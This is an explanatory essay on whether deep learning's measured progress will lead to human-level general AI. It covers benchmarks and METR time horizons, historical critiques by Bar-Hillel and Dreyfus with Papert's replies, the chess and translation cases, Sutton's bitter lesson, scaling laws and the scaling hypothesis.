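# Will deep learning progress reach human-level general ability? The case for extrapolating and the case against

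## What deep learning improves, and the goals it is measured against

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights so that they make fewer errors on data or earn more reward. It is the method behind current chatbots, coding assistants and speech recognition, and its results on most of what researchers measure have improved for more than a decade. Several of the companies that build these systems have a much more distant goal, a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level general ability. People disagree about whether improvement on the measured tasks leads there. Optimists extrapolate, inferring from the observed part of a trend how it will continue. Critics have argued since the 1960s that improving results do not show that a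 method can reach a distant goal.

### How training works

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers can stand for pixels, sounds or pieces of text. The network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. The result becomes an input to the next layer. With the right weights, a deep stack of units can represent very complicated relations between input and output. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, notes that deep networks have existed since the 1970s but took off only around 2010, with huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Large language models now have hundreds of billions of weights, also called parameters,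 which is far too many to set by hand.

Training sets them. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. The training program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the network was. A language model has to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.01, the loss is 4.6; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The program moves all the weights a little that way and repeats the process with more text:

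new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

The training procedure, gradient descent, contains no grammar or chemistry. If a trained model has some of either, it is because that knowledge lowered the loss. But developers want generalization, meaning success on cases that differ from those in training, and a low loss on the training text does not guarantee it.

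A language model's first and largest training stage is pre-training, in which it predicts tokens in text from a large share of the web and many books. People do not need to label this text, because the correct tokens are already in it.

In reinforcement learning, the training signal is instead a score for the model's whole attempt at a task, such as a proof or a computer program. Training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. This trial and error requires a way to recognise a correct answer, but no example of one, so it can take a model past what people have written down wherever a score is available. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. It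 is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Awkwardly, the tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to test.

### Compute, benchmarks and time horizons

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Training a language model that uses all its weights on every token takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute is an input that developers pay for, so a chart of performance against compute shows what they get for their spending. A chart of performance over time also includes the effect of growth in that spending.

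Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for people, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. A benchmark's name can also suggest a broader skill than its tasks test. Mitchell gives the example of tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles. Machines beat the human scores on these tests, and the press reported that computers read better than people. But the tests covered only very limited versions of those skills, and many allowed statistical shortcuts.

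A percentage on a benchmark has no natural unit, and the time horizon is an attempt to supply one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. Success usually falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to the results, of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the fall, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours (it may finish in minutes), and it certainly does not mean that it can stand in for an employee for two hours at a stretch. The tasks are of a particular kind, too: METR (2026) describes the suite as a collection meant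 to capture skills for research or software engineering. In follow-up work METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of leaving the scoring to an algorithm, as it reports in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### What would count as arriving

The goal has at least three versions in common use, and they can give different verdicts on the same machine.

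One version of the goal is a list of tests. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes this prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). We can see whether a machine has passed a test, but a machine that passes may be able to do nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and it had no use outside chess.

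A second version of the goal is defined by work. By 1960 Simon was forecasting machines capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Present-day versions usually leave out manual labour and cover nearly all paid cognitive work. This is much harder to meet by accident, since a job includes finding out what the task is, noticing mistakes and dealing with whatever comes up. But a developer could in principle meet it by training a system on one occupation after another, and that system might still be unable to do a new job that appeared the following year.

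The third version is about how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on researchers looking for alternatives to large language models, compares a Florida teenager with Waymo's self-driving system. The teenager needs 50 supervised hours at the wheel before getting a licence, while Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager has driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 100,000 times as far, not counting simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates the teenager's advantage, because she brings years of seeing and moving to her first lesson, and Waymo's total includes miles driven in ordinary service, not just the minimum it needed to learn. Even so, a correction for both would have to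 be enormous to close the gap.

Results differ on a narrower test of learning, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzle environments whose rules a player has to work out by acting in them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 and took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players. That score relied on a special harness that rival developers could not use, and with the benchmark's standard harness the score was 62.7%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that saturating it does not prove AGI, because closed and predictable puzzles leave out the open-endedness of the real world. Counting actions inside the puzzle also leaves out everything that went into the model beforehand. Two people who agree on these facts could reasonably disagree about how impressive Astra is if one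 defines human level by tests and the other by total learning effort.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Two results from autumn 2026 illustrate the dispute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI was measuring its own systems, but a doubling in seven months is a large change. In November, the research institute Epoch AI published a trial of six models on real tasks from its staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six, which included the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

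These results are consistent with each other, because a system can improve fast and still fall short. What they imply about the future depends on several separate factors.

The most straightforward question is whether the measured trend continues. New data points bear on it directly, as do the supplies of money, chips and text. The evidence from late 2026 mostly suggests that the trend is continuing. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and an estimate that about 80% of the speed-up could come from the use of AI in research and development. The trend has also become harder to measure, because the best models succeed at most of the tasks in older test suites. METR's newer suite has far longer and more open-ended tasks, and the full title of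 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Benchmark scores can improve steadily without tracking the goal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them. He also argues that records of actual use inside OpenAI and Google show success on much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies. It would help to compare scores with something outside the test, such as the judgment of people who need the work done, because more measurements of the same kind cannot answer his objection. METR tried this on a small scale when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

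Whether deep learning can reach human-level ability is a separate question from how fast it is improving. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. He can hold this view and still accept all the measured progress. Transformer reports his opinion but also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Conversely, if money or electricity ran out in 2028, progress might stall even if the method could otherwise have reached human-level ability.

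In much of the public argument, people offer an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. A new benchmark record is strong evidence that the trend continues, weaker evidence that general ability is rising, and still weaker evidence of how far the method will go. A failure at some office task is evidence about the measure, but it doesn't show whether next year's model will fail too.

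### Three shapes the road could have

If a continuous path leads from current systems to human-level ability, each improvement covers part of the distance at a cost developers can afford, and more improvements of the same kind eventually cover the rest. In that case, extrapolation is sound in principle, and the disagreement is about when systems will reach that level.

The path to human-level ability could also be a continuum on which each step takes more resources than the last. Dreyfus compared this possibility to accelerating towards the speed of light, and contrasted it with a break in the path, like the one facing a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. Accelerating an object from rest to 90% of the speed of light takes 1.3 times the energy in its mass. Reaching 99% takes 6.1 times that energy, reaching 99.9% takes 21.4 times, and no finite amount is enough to reach 100%. Human ability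 would be expensive but possible to reach if it corresponded to 99% on such a scale, but developers would run out of money first if it corresponded to the limit. The rising cost is visible only when performance is plotted against compute or cost, because a developer who spends several times more each year may show steady gains over time for years.

With a break, no number of steps of the same kind is enough. The climber makes real progress, and the branches need not get harder to climb. A break is therefore harder to detect than rising difficulty, because progress can be smooth and even easy right up to the top of the tree. To argue for a break, a critic has to identify something that the goal requires and the method cannot supply. An optimist who wants to rule one out needs a reason, beyond a rising curve, to think that the method supplies everything the goal requires.

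## The argument that early success does not show a path to the goal

The argument against trusting early success developed in machine translation, one of the first attempts to make computers handle language. In 1952 the field had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers and spent ten thousand dollars a year. By the end of 1958 it had the equivalent of 200 to 250 and spent about three million dollars a year. The Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported these figures in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), a survey he wrote after visiting nearly all the main American groups. In 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation.

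### The easy problems came first

Early translation programs turned Russian, German and French texts into rough English that an expert reader could often use, and many researchers came to believe that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought this success had misled them, because they had solved many problems "but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. He compared the programs with an average qualified translator and found the gap still enormous.

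An example in the survey's appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel 1960), shows that a count of solved problems can mislead. Bar-Hillel estimates that a twenty-word Russian sentence, with an average of two English renderings per word, has a few tens of thousands of possible renderings as a whole. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four. Only 81 combinations remain, so the program has settled 80% of the words and eliminated more than 99% of the possible renderings. Neither figure measures the remaining effort or shows that the same methods will settle the last four words. Bar-Hillel borrowed the phrase "80% fallacy" for the belief that only a little extra work remained. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain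 unsolved however much effort was made.

Later in the 1960s he extended the point to the whole of AI. In a talk quoted in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), he told AI researchers that going from not doing something at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going on to do it well. He called the opposite belief the fallacy of the first step, according to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023). At a symposium in October 1967 he gave the example of a chess program that plays its first six or seven moves well but may still play the rest of the game badly.

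### A long road and a wrong road

Dreyfus had by then attacked the idea of a first step itself. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of early AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, anyone who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon. Mitchell credits the image to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. Dreyfus also gave a real example, a program that answered questions about baseball in a severely restricted vocabulary and grammar. The anthology described it as an important initial step towards explaining how people understand language.

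Bar-Hillel granted in a talk that the researchers had taken a first step, but accused them of underestimating the next one. In 1972 Dreyfus replied that this was too generous. He argued that nobody can call something a first step, even an easy one, without a reason to think that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. The researchers, he said, might have been moving away from it.

Dreyfus did suggest a way to find out. One of the programs he discussed, by Ross Quillian, stored the meanings of words as a network of links, and Quillian hoped it could learn new words from definitions written in words it already had. It held definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, thought great intelligence would need about a million facts, and he admitted that programs of this generation bogged down as their files grew. Dreyfus wanted to know whether Quillian's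 store of data grew in proportion to the number of entries or exponentially. A larger computer would be enough if it grew in proportion, but no computer would be enough if it grew exponentially, however well the program handled its first 60 words. This is a much better question than whether the program counts as progress, because the answer depends on whether the approach could be extended to the goal.

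Mitchell restated the argument in 2021 in terms of breadth. She lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which the press or a company hailed as a step towards something much more general. She quotes Dreyfus's later definition of the fallacy as the belief that we have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Like Dreyfus, she names common sense as the recurring obstacle.

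Her claim differs from Bar-Hillel's. He doubted that a machine that translated a little would go on to translate well, while she doubts that a machine that does one thing superbly is any closer to doing everything. A machine could therefore be a counterexample to one claim but not the other. GPT-3 is the least clear of her examples, because one language model with one set of weights does many tasks, and whether it counts as narrow is part of what people disagree about.

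### The argument in steps

None of these authors wrote the argument out in premises, but it can take this form:

1. A method has solved some easy cases of a problem, or its results on a partial measure have improved.
2. This happens with methods that can reach the final goal, and nearly as often with methods that cannot, because easy cases often yield to means that fail on hard ones.
3. An observation that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives the claim little support.
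4. So the early success gives little support to the claim that the method can reach the goal.
5. Anyone who makes that claim needs further grounds, such as success on a case that a dead-end method would probably fail, or an account of what the goal requires and how the method supplies it.

The argument refutes one inference, that a system will reach a goal because it keeps improving. If a system's score starts at zero and closes half of the remaining distance to 80% each year, it will be 40%, 60%, 70%, 75% and so on. The score improves every year but never passes 80%, so the system never reaches a goal of 95%.

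The argument has no premise about what the goal requires, so it cannot show that the goal is out of reach. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel both concluded at times that it was, and they needed separate arguments to support that conclusion.

Most people who extrapolate from past progress think that early success makes reaching the goal more likely, not that it proves the goal will be reached. Premise 2 is therefore the one to examine, because it is a claim about probabilities and may be true for some methods and tests and false for others.

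### How far success should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Call the road "open" if the method in use leads to the goal and "blocked" if it does not. Then

P(open | success) = P(success | open) × P(open) / [P(success | open) × P(open) + P(success | blocked) × P(blocked)]

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone starts with a probability of 0.3 that deep learning can reach human-level general ability. She thinks early success has a probability of 0.9 if it can and 0.8 if it cannot. Seeing early success then raises her probability only slightly, to (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.83, or about 0.33.

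Now suppose the mark is much harder, and the system would reach it with probability 0.5 on an open road and 0.1 on a blocked one. If the system reaches it, her belief rises from the same starting point of 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.22, or about 0.68. If the system misses, her belief falls to about 0.19. How far a success raises her belief depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how impressive the result looks. That ratio is 0.9 to 0.8 in the first case and five to one in the second.

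The main reason to put the chance of early success on a blocked road as high as 0.8 is the history that Dreyfus collected in 1965. In 1957 a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Two years later their General Problem Solver handled simple formal puzzles, but by the end of 1962 Newell was reporting that most of the basic problems of organising such programs were wholly or partly unsolved. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would doubt that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that nothing had followed. If programs that stall usually begin well, a good beginning does not show which ones will stall. His sample is small, though, and a program that had stalled by 1965 was not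 necessarily on a blocked road.

Repeated successes can strengthen weak evidence, especially when the tests have little in common. If ten early successes were independent, each with the ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, together they would raise belief from 0.3 to about 0.58. But successes with one method are rarely independent. If ten tests all reward fluent writing or solving well-defined puzzles, the method may succeed on all of them for the same reason, and then the last nine successes add little to the first.

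Agreeing on a hard mark is also difficult. Bar-Hillel offered to produce Russian sentences that any translation program of the day would get badly wrong. He saw that programmers could always add the right answer for a known sentence, but that this fix would fail on the next one. A mark must therefore include cases the developers have not seen if it is to distinguish approaches that can reach the goal from those that cannot. Sceptics, meanwhile, can keep moving the mark. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) described how they can object that a chess-playing machine did not learn to play, or that it learned only under special conditions and not through conversation in English. Both sides can guard against this by stating the mark and the two probabilities before they see the result.

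### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Papert's memo, a draft from January 1968, is furious in tone, and much of it is about Dreyfus's competence and manners, but several of Papert's objections are good.

Papert accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was unsolvable whenever one procedure failed to solve it. Dreyfus had complained that computers take too long to search long lists. Papert answered that Dreyfus was imagining a machine that reads every entry in turn, and was overlooking alphabetical order. In an unsorted list of a million names, a program that starts at the top checks about 500,000 names on average before finding the right one. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program that repeatedly halves it can find any name in about 20 checks.

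Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the early programs had failed because their tasks were too much for the machines, that left open what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. He wrote that Dreyfus had a theory of computation with "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This referred to Dreyfus's mistaken claim that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, which Dreyfus had used to explain why machines played checkers well and chess badly. Papert accepts an average of seven legal moves in a position, which gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences of twenty moves. A machine exploring a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years. The checkers program played well without exploring everything, so the two games differed only in degree.

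Papert thought the charge of stagnation came from looking at the wrong things. Dreyfus drew his examples from an anthology of the earliest papers, and Papert suspected that several of the programs had played badly because of ordinary programming errors. He argued that as a field matures, its researchers turn from complete demonstrations to technical problems, which looks to an outsider like a halt. In aviation, for example, the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later contributors included metallurgists who could do neither.

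Bayes' rule also shows how strong this reply is. If a small computer with a buggy program would almost certainly fail whether or not the road is open, its failure is very weak evidence that the road is blocked, so early failure can be just as uninformative as early success. For example, if the probability of failure is 0.95 on an open road and 1 on a blocked one, a failure lowers the probability that the road is open only from 0.30 to 0.29.

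Papert thought a sensible critic should say whether a project is blocked because no finite machine could do it, because nobody yet knows how to program it, or only because it lacks money or enough talented people. He believed a mildly intelligent robot was held up mostly by a lack of money and people, while Dreyfus thought no digital computer could achieve it. Papert also defended the ordinary practice of using partial success to decide where to work next, which is a much weaker claim than that the goal is near.

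A larger machine might succeed, but Papert had little evidence that one would beyond the steady improvement of the programs he knew. He could also make the sceptic's argument himself. In 1969 he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple neural networks, which about a hundred groups had tried out as learning machines. Dreyfus quotes their verdict that the machines usually worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly as the tasks got harder, and he calls the enthusiasm for perceptrons a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy. Those networks are the ancestors of today's deep networks, so here too a doubter was right about the early machines, but that judgment was a poor guide to what their larger descendants could do.

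### What happened in chess

Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess title within ten years. A year later, he wrote with Newell and Shaw that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power needed to simulate human thought. They were writing about problem solving in general, not the chess title, but they based the claim partly on their experience with chess. Their chess program was not fully debugged at the time, and in its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

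Dreyfus thought such programs played badly because they could do only part of what a human player does. A human player first notices that some part of the board looks promising or dangerous, and only then works through particular moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Programs could only count out, and in chess the number of sequences grows exponentially with each move they look ahead. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he put chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

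In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had only reported the state of the art in 1965, and he was right about that. But his claim that a different sort of computer would be needed was a forecast, and Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital one.

Forbes writes that Bar-Hillel planned to use a chess program's opening moves as his example of the first-step fallacy at the 1967 symposium, but the day before his talk, Papert praised Greenblatt's program. Papert also repeated a psychologist's advice that new teachers should first train circus animals, because a trainer whose lion learns nothing can blame only himself. In his talk, Bar-Hillel conceded that he seemed to have been wrong about chess. He answered the advice about lions with a story about a young teacher who tried to teach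 them chess and then conversation, went into the cage for a whole night, and did not come back.

He later went to MIT and played the program himself. It made standard opening moves, taking about a second or less for each. At the tenth move he deliberately chose one that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and made a terrible blunder. Bar-Hillel's original example had been right about this program, which played the opening well but could not play the rest of the game.

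Thirty years after that, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, chiefly by counting out. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead produces 729 million sequences. A machine that examined a thousand positions a second would spend more than eight days on them. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second and would have needed less than four seconds. It also skipped lines that could not affect its choice, which let it look much further ahead. The exponential growth that worried Dreyfus remained, and perfect play, which would mean searching something like 10¹²⁰ paths through the game, is still out of reach. But beating the best human did not require perfect play, and a computer could search far enough ahead to do it.

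Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that a human player considers well under 100 positions before a move. So Dreyfus may have been right that people do not play by counting out, but he was wrong about what a machine needs to win. Papert had warned against Dreyfus's inference from how thinking feels to us to how a machine must work.

Simon's forecast was also wrong, by thirty years. Chess had been treated as a milestone because it is hard for people. Mitchell now lists it among the tasks that proved relatively easy for machines, while carrying on a conversation or walking down a crowded pavement proved much harder. Deep Blue's title win answered Bar-Hillel's question about chess but not Mitchell's, because Deep Blue's skill did not extend to anything else.

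### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel went further in his doubts about machine translation. He claimed to have almost a proof that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". His argument starts from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

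The word "pen" can mean either a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Other languages usually have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen" describes where a child found his toy box. Any competent reader immediately understands that "pen" means a playpen here. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so, and he gave his reasons in an appendix.

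Nearby words are not always enough to determine which sense of a word is meant. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start the field, had suggested that a machine could find a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. But "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words and need different senses of "pen". Readers use their knowledge of the world to choose the right sense. They know, for example, that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. No dictionary or program of the time contained that knowledge.

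Bar-Hillel's colleagues replied that the missing knowledge could be put into the machine. He answered that this would mean giving it a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". A large store of facts would not be enough either, because in a sense people know infinitely many. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. She infers these facts when she needs them instead of memorising them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make such inferences, but nobody had made a serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones in the right circumstances.

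Bar-Hillel's argument is an excellent criticism of the programs of 1960. It identifies something the goal requires, shows with an example that the existing method lacks it, and explains why the obvious repair would not work. But it falls short of a proof at the last step, because the lack of a proposed method does not establish that no program is imaginable. In Papert's terms, Bar-Hillel had found a gap in current knowledge and reported it as an absolute limit. He is also inconsistent about how much he claims. In the survey he rules out success altogether, while in the appendix he writes mostly about the foreseeable future, which is as much as his evidence could support.

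He had also assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia. Modern translation systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and nobody gives them a table of the sizes of boxes and pens. But a model can predict text about children, toys and playpens more easily if it has learned what usually fits inside what. Current language models routinely translate the story of Little John and new sentences of the same kind correctly, though how far this amounts to knowledge of the world is a separate question.

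The method that worked resembles one that Bar-Hillel had warned against. His survey advised researchers never to let a machine choose between translations purely by how frequent they are. A neural network also chooses by learned probabilities, but these depend on the whole passage and not just on how common a word is. Bar-Hillel feared that smooth, grammatical output would hide errors from readers who did not know the original. That concern has held up better than his advice, since fluent mistranslation is a familiar fault of today's systems.

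Whether machines have met his full standard depends on the languages and the text. Current systems come close to an average qualified translator on everyday prose between widely written languages such as English and Spanish, and people read vast amounts of unedited machine translation. Results are worse for languages with little written material to train on. For contracts, drug leaflets and novels, where errors have serious consequences or style matters, clients commonly pay a person to revise the machine's draft or to translate from scratch. In 1960, Bar-Hillel had recommended such a partnership between machine and editor as the only reasonable short-range aim.

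By the early 1970s Bar-Hillel had softened his position a little. In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, he still thought that the attempt to match a good human translator had led to a dead end, but he admitted that he had used "high quality" in much too absolute a sense. A translation that serves one reader in one situation may be useless to another, so there was never a single standard for a machine to meet.

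In both chess and translation, the doubters were right that the goal was far away and that the programs of the day would not reach it, but wrong to claim that no digital computer could. In chess, the existing method eventually worked. Deep Blue searched through sequences of moves as the programs of the 1950s had, with vastly more computing power and a great deal of refinement. In translation, dictionaries and hand-written rules did fall short, much as Bar-Hillel said they would, and machines reached the goal by a different method. Critics can therefore be right that a method will fail even when its supporters are right that computers can reach the goal.

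These are only two cases, and machines eventually did well in both. They show that a confident claim of impossibility can be wrong, but not how often such claims are wrong, because a goal that no machine can reach would look just like one that machines had not reached yet.

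## The view that the current trend leads to human-level ability

Deep Blue won at chess by doing what the programs of the 1950s had done, on a vastly faster computer. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI usually advances this way. Over 70 years of research, he wrote, the most effective methods by a large margin have been general ones that can use more computation.

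Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan a project as if their computing power were fixed, so the main way to do better is to build in human knowledge, such as principles of good chess. This works for a while. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it takes the lead. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where the winning programs relied on search, learning or both. He writes that the chess researchers who had built in human understanding "were not good losers" and dismissed the winning method as brute force.

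These cases support betting on general methods over hand-built ones. They are weaker evidence of how far any general method will go, and all four fields had a clear measure of success, which human-level general ability lacks. People who extrapolate from large language models draw on Sutton's lesson, but he does not think these models are the general method to bet on. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end, because they learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions.

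### How the scaling laws work

Sutton put no number on how much more computation helps. A team at OpenAI did so a year later. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, among them Dario Amodei, trained language models of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion weights, and recorded the loss of each. When they spent each amount of compute as efficiently as they could, the loss followed a simple rule:

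L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% drop. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The gains were small but remarkably steady. Some of the team's trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range, and the shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference.

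The rule cannot hold for ever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. "My sister's name is" has thousands of reasonable continuations. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with the formula

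L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these two penalties, while a and b set how quickly they shrink.

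The formula changed how developers spent their money. Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team found that the number of weights and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had used about the same compute to train four times as many weights on only 300 billion tokens.

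The published constants were wrong, however. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula, as they describe in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). Hoffmann's team had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them. In place of 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28, the refit gave

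L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

With these constants, Gopher's loss should be about 0.18 above the floor of 1.82, and Chinchilla's about 0.16 above it. The correction did not change the practical advice to increase model size and data together, because the two exponents are nearly equal.

If a developer spends ten times Chinchilla's compute and divides the increase evenly between weights and data, total loss falls by less than 3%, but the part above the loss floor, E, falls by about a third. Whether the trend looks nearly exhausted or healthy therefore depends on E, which can only be estimated by fitting the curve. The refit alone changed that estimate by 0.13, nearly as much as Chinchilla's whole distance from the floor.

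Developers no longer use either formula as a guide to training. Both describe particular datasets and network designs, and developers often train smaller models on far more data than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. But the general finding, that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow, has lasted.

### Why predicting text might take general ability

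Scaling laws describe prediction error. The idea that scaling also leads to intelligence is best known from Gwern Branwen's *The scaling hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3. The essay defines the hypothesis as the claim that intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a very large scale. On this view, nothing else is needed, because small networks with little data memorise or pick up superficial patterns, while large ones given hard and varied problems have to learn what underlies the patterns.

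Arithmetic is a simple example. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model could lower its loss on pages of sums by memorising the ones it has seen, but it would fail on the rest and use up weights it needs for other things. A model that has learned to add predicts all of them with far fewer weights. Gwern extends this argument to everything people write about. A network learns common words and grammar early, because they affect almost every token. After that, its remaining errors come increasingly from places where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or what a character believes, and it can only lower its loss further by getting those right.

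These late gains barely change the average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on following an argument, and that a model raises its probability for that token from 0.01 to 0.9. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045. A tiny improvement in loss can therefore reflect a large improvement in reasoning, but it could also come from slightly better guesses about punctuation, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

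There is direct evidence that learning to predict data can lead a network to model what produced it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match. However, Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and the network saw millions of games. Ordinary text is a much patchier record of a much larger world, so the experiment does not show how completely a network trained on text would model that world.

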